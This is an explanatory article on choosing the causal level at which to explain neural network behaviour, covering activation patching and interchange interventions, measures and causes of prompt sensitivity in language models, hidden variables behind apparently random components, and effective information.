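# Choosing the causal level at which to explain neural network behaviour

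## Neural networks, interventions and levels of description

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, governed by numbers that are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. An explanation of the network's behaviour can use different levels of description, such as single neurons, larger parts of the network, the steps of an algorithm, or the task a user wanted done. Behaviour that follows a simple rule at one level can look haphazard at another, so an explanation can fail merely because it uses the wrong level.

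Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, continues the words "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo". There are at least four ways to describe how this happens.

The most detailed of them describes neurons, the smallest units in the network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons behind the same model's answer to a similar question, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer, and from these they chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions made particular sense. A few respond to places in Texas, a few to the idea of a state, and four to contexts where the name of a capital is expected. One of those four has a surprisingly large effect. By rescaling its activity and leaving the other neurons'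 settings alone, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas") on most of their 50 questions.

A coarser description uses attention heads, which are larger components. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated each head's output into the vocabulary words closest to it. On the Japan prompt, some heads translate to words like "cities" and others to "Tokyo". That suggests a third description, a two-step algorithm that identifies the task (give the capital of a country) and then retrieves the attribute of Japan that the task calls for. A user would give a fourth description, that somebody asked for the capital of Japan and got it.

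All four descriptions can be true at once. They differ greatly in size, since the model has about 459,000 neurons and 1,024 attention heads, while the other two descriptions contain only two steps and one request. They also differ in what they let a person predict. An engineer can use the neuron description to find which number to rescale. The two-step description implies that if the task changed from "capital" to "currency" while the country stayed the same, the answer would be "yen", whichever neurons were involved.

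### From tokens to a prediction

Llama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, in this model a list of 4,096 numbers. From then on every position in the text has its own running total, called the residual stream, and the layers of the network add to it one after another. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the stream after layer $i$ is

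$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}^{(i-1)}$ is the stream as it left the previous layer, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. In the Japan prompt, the prediction comes from the stream at the last word, "is". That stream starts with no information about Japan, so any it later contains must have come through attention.

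An MLP block, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It expands the 4,096 numbers of the stream into 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096. The neurons that Arora and colleagues traced are entries in the list of 14,336 numbers. After the last of the 32 layers, one more matrix converts the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In this example, "Tokyo" has the highest probability.

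A network's parameters, also called weights, are the entries of its matrices, and training sets their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes training as a cycle, repeated trillions of times, in which the network predicts the next word of a text and an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. After training, the parameters are the same for every prompt. An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on one particular input, so activations change with every prompt. Most of the experiments relevant here consist of deliberately changing activations.

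### Causal models and interventions

Researchers change activations rather than just recording them because a recording can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. For example, a small classifier might be trained to recover the word "Japan" from a component's activations even if nothing downstream uses that information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

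The remedy comes from interventionism, a view of causation that Millière and Buckner take from James Woodward. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable stays fixed. Interventionism belongs to a wider family of theories that treat causes as handles for manipulating their effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Explaining an outcome therefore means saying what would have been different if something else had been different.

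A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant. Downstream variables are then recomputed from the new value, while upstream variables stay the same. A neural network is a causal model in this sense, with activations as the variables and weights supplying the rules. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), any program can also be represented as a causal model. A network and an algorithm proposed to explain it are therefore objects of the same kind, so one can intervene on both and compare the results.

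The Stanford AI Lab gives a worked example of such a comparison. A small network takes in three numbers and always outputs their sum. One hypothesis about how it does this is that it adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S1, keeps the third number separately as w, and then adds S1 and w. On the input [1, 3, 5], the hypothesized model has S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it has S1 = 9 and outputs 15. If the model is run on [1, 3, 5] again with S1 set to 9, the value from the other input, it must output 14 because the third number is still 5.

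That is an interchange intervention on the hypothesis, and the experimenter must also perform the matching one on the network. Suppose we guess that a hidden neuron, L3, plays the role of S1. The experimenter records L3's activation on [4, 5, 6], runs the network on [1, 3, 5], and overwrites L3 with the recorded value. If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence that L3 carries the partial sum.

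The table shows what other results were possible, assuming that L3 alone carries the quantity on the left and that the network adds the remaining inputs as usual.

| What L3 carries | On [1, 3, 5] | On [4, 5, 6] | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | – | – | 9 |
| The first number | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 4 | 9 | 14 |
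| The complete sum | 9 | 15 | 15 |

Every row describes a network that adds perfectly, so ordinary testing on inputs and outputs would not tell them apart. The swap distinguishes most of the rows, but two of them both give 12. If the source is [2, 5, 9] instead of [4, 5, 6], the first of these gives 10 and the second gives 15. This is why the hypothesis has to predict the network's output over many swaps before anyone should believe it. When it does so on all inputs, S1 is a causal abstraction of L3, a relation with its own formal theory.

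In a language model, the same operation is usually called activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A researcher records a component's activation on the first prompt, then runs the model on the second and inserts the recorded activation. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Berlin", that component carries information relevant to the answer.

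It is less clear which information the component carries, because a component carrying the country and one carrying the finished answer would both turn "Berlin" into "Paris", much as two of the rows above both gave 12. We can separate these cases by patching from "The capital city of Japan is" into "The currency of India is", whose normal answer is "rupee". If the two-step algorithm is right, patching whatever carries the task should give "New Delhi", patching whatever carries the country should give "yen", and patching whatever carries the retrieved answer should give "Tokyo". The algorithm therefore makes falsifiable predictions about the network's wiring, although it doesn't specify any neurons or heads.

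### Marr's three levels

The best-known account of levels of description comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who illustrated it with a supermarket cash register in his book *Vision* (1982). The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for them in two piles should come to the same amount, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of starting from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, since a child with a pencil may be following the same steps as the register's wires and transistors.

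Marr thought the three levels were only loosely coupled, so some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical mechanism of vision. The Necker cube is a line drawing whose depth seems to flip back and forth. The brain must contain a network with two stable states to produce this effect, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing could depict.

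He also pointed out that any representation makes some information easier to see and other information harder to see. An Arabic numeral makes it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but hard to tell whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. For example, the digits of 16, 32, 64 and 128 show no obvious pattern, but in binary each number is a one followed by zeros.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models. They put the training objective, next-word prediction, at the top, the model's representations and processes in the middle, and its weights and units at the bottom. Strictly speaking, the hardware is the chips, but people rarely want to explain those. They acknowledge that the line between the lower two levels is blurred in neural networks, and the Japan example supports this. An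 attention head is part of the network's wiring, but a head whose output translates to "cities" also looks like a step in an algorithm. For causal explanation, it is probably best to treat a level as a choice of variables and to expect more than three levels.

Being able to inspect everything in a neural network does not remove the need to choose a causal level at which to explain it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and set a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy, and that in an obvious sense they already know all the low-level causal facts. Someone with the full list of weights can work out the answer to any prompt by running the model on it. But the list does not show which prompts the model will treat similarly, or which activations affected the output and which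 could have been different without changing it. It also does not directly answer the questions the Stanford AI Lab thinks people are asking, such as whether a model is robust to some kind of input or safe to deploy.

Moving to a higher level of description does not by itself explain a model's behaviour. Millière and Buckner apply the term "re-description fallacy" to "it predicts the next token" as much as to "it multiplies matrices". Both statements are true of the model whatever it does, so neither can explain why it did one thing and not another. Similarly, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and one of Yang's co-authors, says in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* that researchers have the recipe for a language model and even know some of the substitutions, as a baker might, without knowing the chemistry. She does not think there is a single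 right level either, and leaves open whether a language model is more like a brain, a mind or a society.

The weights are compatible with every correct description of the model, so they cannot determine which one to use. The neuron account, the head account and the two-step account of "Tokyo" would all follow from the same eight billion numbers. The choice depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to edit one stored fact needs to know about components. Predicting whether the model will still output "Tokyo" when the question is worded differently requires a variable that keeps its meaning across wordings, and a list of neurons may not contain one.

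Sometimes a model's behaviour suggests that the level of explanation is wrong. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could count the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 and with 17% accuracy when it was 29. This is bizarre if we think of the model as simply counting, because 29 is no harder to reach than 30. It is much less surprising given that the model's training rewarded likely text, since the number 30 is presumably more common in writing than 29. The explanation has to include how common the answer is, which no description of a counting procedure would do.

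Language models often show this kind of apparent disorder. Their answers can change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing what it asks, and different wordings can appear to engage different components. Our description of these cases may also be missing a variable. But poor measurement would produce the same appearance, and so would a model that really is disordered inside, in which case a tidy high-level explanation would be invented. When does apparent disorder at one level give a good reason to try another, and what evidence would show that the order found at the new level was already there?

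## How much small prompt changes alter a model's output

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or accuracy changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing what it asks. Someone might change the formatting, such as punctuation, spacing, letter case or the labels on a list of options, or the wording, such as replacing "tell me about" with "describe". Many prompts also include a few solved examples before the real question (few-shot prompting), and the order of those examples can matter. A user can also convey the same task with an instruction, examples or both.

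Researchers cannot always tell whether changing a prompt also changes the question. An instruction and a set of examples, for instance, rarely carry exactly the same information. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, ask models how two sentences are related, using some prompts that emphasise agreement and others that emphasise contradiction. A model that leans towards "contradiction" under the second kind of prompt is arguably following a hint, so they want researchers to record the direction of a prompt's effect as well as its size. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a more practical test. A change preserves meaning if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. Typos pass this test, although a human reader would notice them.

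### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose we put ten questions to one model in five wordings, A to E, and get these results.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–5 | right | right | right | right | right |
| Question 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Question 7 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Question 8 | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Question 9 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
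| Question 10 | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The average accuracy is 74%. The spread, the best accuracy minus the worst, is 20 percentage points. The variance is 64 squared points, so the standard deviation is 8 points. Adding another wording can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over thirty formats is not directly comparable with one over five.

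Other measures work question by question. PromptSensiScore, which Liu and Chu (2026) use in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, takes every pair of wordings and finds the share of pairs in which the model is right under one and wrong under the other. For each of questions 7 to 10 that share is six pairs out of ten, and for the rest it is zero, so the average over all ten questions is 0.24. Romanou and colleagues instead split the variance of the individual right and wrong answers into two parts:

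$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance that arises because some questions are harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance that arises because the model answers the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. In the table, the total variance is 0.192 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.096, or half.

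The two kinds of measure can disagree, because average accuracy can stay steady across wordings while many individual answers change. If the model made the same number of errors on questions 7 to 10 but they fell more evenly across the wordings, the spread would drop to 10 points, while PromptSensiScore and the prompt share would stay the same.

Chance can also look like sensitivity to the prompt. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, a problem that *JudgeSense* (2026) raises for models that grade other models' work. Small tests add more noise. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% on a 77-question test, which looks like severe sensitivity, but 63%, 62% and 63% on 1,037 questions with the same prompts.

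### Early findings and the delimiter study

In the best-known early result, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. Other early work found that reordering the examples in a prompt could also cause large swings, and that the best order for one model often worked poorly for another. In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023.

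In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions and solved examples fixed and varied only the character separating the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by changing the character.

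GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an even larger spread of 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". But its average was 69% and its standard deviation about 9 points, so much of the spread comes from "?" alone. The effect also depends heavily on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same characters changed the open models' scores by only 2 to 10 points.

When Su and colleagues added a line specifying which character separated the examples, Qwen's average score on MMLU rose from 50% to 64%. Some of its earlier errors may have come from trouble telling where one example ended and the next began, rather than from not knowing the answers.

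### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A reported drop in accuracy depends partly on how the researcher decided which answers were right. Rule-based scorers look for an answer in a fixed form, so a scorer that compares words will mark "fifty years" wrong if the reference answer is "50 years". Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, rather than checking a written answer. In either case, a new prompt could change the form of the answer, and hence the score, without changing the substance of the answer a user would get.

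Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that conventional scoring methods explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Older models' scores also varied less with this method, so improvements in newer models don't fully explain the result. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark whose rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions.

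Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, provide a cleaner demonstration because they changed the scorer but kept the answers fixed. They asked five small models to reason before answering ARC questions, but scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, worse than guessing, because the replies began with words like "Let" or "Looking". Searching the same replies for the final answer raised the average to 76%.

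These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the early numbers, but they don't rule out sensitivity to prompts. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers, and correctness was the same across all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. The figure was 86% on ARC but 52% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. They found this reassuring, but on more than a quarter of the questions, changing the template still changed whether the answer was right. Random sampling is not an obvious explanation, since the models always picked their most probable next token. The average barely moved because gains and losses roughly cancelled, as they could in the table above.

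*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a model judge's instructions changes its individual verdicts, even when its overall agreement with people looks stable. This is less of a concern for Hua and colleagues' findings because a second judge gave nearly the same results and human markers mostly agreed with the first. Scoring probably explains most of the largest swings in average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Su and colleagues used a standard evaluation package rather than a judge that assesses meaning, so it is unclear how much of their 18 to 46 point swings would remain if such a judge rescored the answers.

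### Whether sensitivity has fallen

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the largest accuracy loss within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
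| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The commercial models handled stray characters far better than Llama 3.1 8B did, but they handled typos hardly any better. A scoring artefact is less plausible as an explanation for the typo results, because a misspelt question still requires the same kind of answer. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, but a language model wrote them and may have tidied the questions into a form that is easy for other models.

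Romanou and colleagues found that prompt changes accounted for roughly half the variance in correctness for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so some of that variance may be run-to-run noise.

Other recent results suggest more stability. In Ku's law-test study, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points whether the prompt was a bare question, included long expert instructions or demanded only the answer letter. Both models were right about 98% of the time, which leaves little room to vary. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a related pattern: across 132,000 prompt variants, prompts with higher average scores were also more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) avoids the ceiling by studying choices rather than accuracy. It asks models whether to attend first to a living subject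 or to an object, and it found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded questions. Two judges had closely screened the rewordings, so the result covers careful paraphrase and not the messier changes real users make.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably stop small prompt changes from altering a model's output. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss due to typos and similar changes by only 0.4 points, from 2.8 to 2.4. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which studies models that score a robot's progress from images, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models are not reliably less sensitive either. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no clear relation between size and the spread of results among ten models of one to eight billion parameters, and Su and colleagues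 found Llama 70B about as fragile as Llama 8B.

Models are now only slightly sensitive to clean rewordings of questions they nearly always get right, and some of the old figures were inflated to begin with. There is no strong evidence that sensitivity has gone away for damaged text or for questions near the limit of a model's ability. The commercial models in the table date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

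### Distances between hidden states

Measuring sensitivity does not explain it. Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account that starts from the hidden state, the vector in the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings at some layer, with $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$, and let $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ be the probability that the rest of the network then gives to a next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as a straight line near one point, gives

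$$\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}$ records how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of two vectors like this cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

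If either the distance between two equivalent prompts or the length of the gradient were close to zero, the two wordings would have to give nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu measured both in 11 models of up to four billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models scatter equivalent prompts instead of clustering them as a classifier would.

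That comparison is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to length one, and two such vectors can never be more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must be on a different scale. Residual stream vectors also tend to get longer as layers add to them, which would increase the distances between them even if their directions stayed similar.

The output can also change very little when the bound is high. If the gradient is (2, 0) and the hidden states differ by (0, 3), the bound is 6 but the first-order change is zero, because the difference is perpendicular to the gradient.

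Some better evidence supports the account. Within each model series, a higher average bound was associated with a higher PromptSensiScore. Typos usually moved the hidden state more than paraphrases did, which fits the losses in accuracy that Romanou and colleagues found. Liu and Chu also used an interchange intervention, overwriting the hidden state from one wording with the state from another. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49, about a twelvefold difference in probability, to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the network and to 0.73 at three-quarters. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden state, but the result is expected, because the prediction is read from that state at the end and a later swap leaves fewer layers in which any other difference can act.

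The bound therefore does not show which part of the difference matters. A single distance combines changes in the inferred task, changes in the expected answer format and harmless traces of the wording. For example, some of Liu and Chu's templates do not include an instruction to answer with a letter, so a low probability for the right letter may only mean that the model was about to write a sentence.

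### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the output down by the words of the question instead. They mask some of the words and record $v$, a score that rises with the probability of the right answer. The interaction between "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, is

$$I_{\{\text{green, hand}\}} = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

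This is whatever the pair contributes beyond the two words separately. For a larger set of words $S$, the same idea gives

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

where $S'$ runs over all the subsets of $S$, and $v(S')$ is the score with only those words visible. Adding up all the interactions returns the original score exactly, and in practice a small share of them accounts for most of it.

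Qin and colleagues then made minor changes to the template around the question, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the models they examined, about half of the important interactions changed sign when the answer changed. Even when the answer stayed the same, most changed sign or at least doubled or halved in size.

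They turned this into a score and applied it to 50 open models. Fine-tuned models were steadier than their base models, larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series, and models that use all their parameters on every token were steadier than those that use only some. Adding solved examples also helped, and the first example usually helped most. This is some evidence that examples specify a task better than an instruction alone, although Su and colleagues' results with delimiters show that examples bring their own formatting problems. The finding about size conflicts with the output-based studies above, perhaps because a model's interactions can become steadier even when its accuracy does not.

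Interactions match the output exactly for any function, so the match cannot show that the network computes its answer from these word combinations. Qin and colleagues also found that interactions among many words were the least stable. Part of the reason may be that these interactions combine many outputs, and small shifts in each can add up. A four-word interaction, for example, combines 16 outputs, most of them for incomplete questions.

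Still, when most interactions change but the answer does not, the changes must offset one another enough that the same answer still scores highest. The analysis doesn't explain why they would. Like the Taylor bound, it has no variable for what two wordings have in common, such as the task they both set. Yang and colleagues look for that common task in attention heads that different prompts share.

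## Why components can look random, and what makes a level the right one

A component can have a large effect on every prompt and still look random. Suppose we give a model many prompts about Japan, half about its capital and half about its currency. One attention head raises the logit for "Tokyo" by 2 on the capital prompts and lowers it by 2 on the currency prompts. A researcher who doesn't sort the prompts by task will find an average effect of 0 and a variance of 4, which looks like noise even though the effect is constant within each task.

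Let Z be 1 when the prompt asks for the capital and 0 when it asks for the currency, and let Y be the head's effect. According to the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z])$$

The first term on the right is the average variance that remains among prompts with the same value of Z. The second is the variance of the group averages. Here the first term is 0 and the second is 4, so Z accounts for all the variance that looked random. Romanou and colleagues' split between item and prompt variance uses the same law, with the question in place of Z.

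A nearly correct variable can explain little of the variance in a head's effect. If a researcher's guess at Z is right for three-quarters of the prompts in each group, the group averages are only +1 and −1. The guess then accounts for 1 of the total variance of 4, and the other 3 still looks like noise. Averaging the absolute size of the effect would give 2, which would show that the head matters but not when it favours "Tokyo".

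### Inputs that matter only together

Sometimes no single variable reduces the variance, but two together eliminate it. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose inputs A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning either input alone leaves the output as uncertain as before. Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A and B each share 0 bits with the output individually, but the pair shares 1 bit with it, which is all of the output's uncertainty.

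Suppose an output is 1 only when two inputs, A and B, differ, and each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A researcher who tests one variable at a time would discard both, because neither alone predicts the output. Interventions can miss them too. Switching A from 0 to 1 while B stays fixed always changes the output, but it raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, so the average effect is zero. The researcher needs the high-level variable "A and B differ", which a network may spread over many neurons. If the output is instead 1 when an odd number of three such inputs are 1, no pair of inputs predicts it either. Failing to find a pattern with one or two variables is therefore weak evidence that a component is random.

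### Apparent randomness does not prove that a hidden variable exists

If a network always picks its most probable next token, the whole prompt determines a component's effect. Putting each prompt in its own group therefore reduces the remaining variance to zero, but it explains nothing, because a new prompt belongs to none of the groups. A useful Z has to be much simpler than a list of prompts, and there may not be one. Training could in principle produce a head whose effects of +2 and −2 follow no rule shorter than the list.

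A search for Z can also find a false match by chance. Suppose a head's effects on ten prompts are as random as coin tosses, and a researcher checks 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no properties of the prompts, such as whether they contain a comma. Each property has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the effects perfectly in one direction or the other. If the properties are independent and each is equally likely to hold or not hold for any prompt, the chance that at least one matches is about 86%.

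Testing Z on new prompts helps rule out an accidental match, which has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting the sign of the head's effect on all of ten more prompts. A researcher can also change Z while keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible, and check whether the head's effect changes sign. Until Z has passed tests like these, it is a guess about why the component looks random.

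### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Engineers have a good high-level description of a microprocessor in terms of adders, registers that hold numbers, and the cycle in which the chip reads an instruction and carries it out. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would find that description. They simulated all 3,510 switching transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

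First they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,560 transistors the damage stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and a game fails if it happens to need the function that the damage has broken, so these results don't show that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

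The recordings were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all of them as independent predicted their joint activity badly. In XOR, likewise, any two of A, B and the output are independent, but the three together are not.

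Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within regions of the chip and found rhythms like those in brain recordings, which were by-products of the computation. They then looked for causal links with Granger causality, which checks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. This correctly identified the link from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the link in the other direction. Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these tracked real variables, namely the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but this still didn't explain how the chip processes information.

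The methods did not reveal the chip's design partly because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the damage experiments would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. The current instruction is a hidden variable, like Z in the first example, and a transistor's importance looks arbitrary without it. They also point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any, but their methods did not look for parts within parts.

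Causal experiments are therefore not enough if the variables are wrong. Forcing a transistor on is a valid intervention, but "this transistor" and "this game" are at the wrong levels to reveal an adder. Jonas and Kording admit that they used the methods naively, so the study doesn't show that the methods always fail. A researcher studying a language model can also write prompts that differ only in the task or only in the country, an advantage they lacked.

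Once someone has proposed the right variables, causal tests work better than the alternatives. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten systems with agreed high-level explanations, plus versions in which they deliberately made the explanation wrong. Of the over thirty metrics they tried, only causal ones reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when those metrics also tested the parts that the explanation left out. However, they matched the low-level variables to the high-level ones by hand, so their result is about checking a level rather than finding it.

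### Effective information

One possible way to choose the right level is to compare levels by their effective information, as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed. Effective information is the mutual information between a system's state and its next state when an experimenter sets the first state at random, with every state equally likely. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a coarser description scores higher than a more detailed one.

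Take a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three. From the fourth, it stays put. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all of this uncertainty in one case out of four, and leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the other three. The effective information is therefore

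$$EI = 2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Merging the first three states into one, called M, leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. The starting state now completely determines the next one, and if the experimenter sets each state half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (Hoel, 2017) describes a family of systems like this one. With eight states, the detailed score falls to 0.55 bits while the merged score stays at 1. Merging can also raise the score when nothing is random. If the first three states all lead to the first state with certainty, the detailed score is again 0.81, because three different causes have the same effect.

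In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the gain comes from changing the states' probabilities. If the four states are equally likely, the merged state M occurs three-quarters of the time, but the merged calculation gives it a probability of only half. With consistent probabilities, the merged description carries 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. Aaronson argues that the detailed state is always at least as useful for prediction as the merged one, because anyone who knows the first can work out the second.

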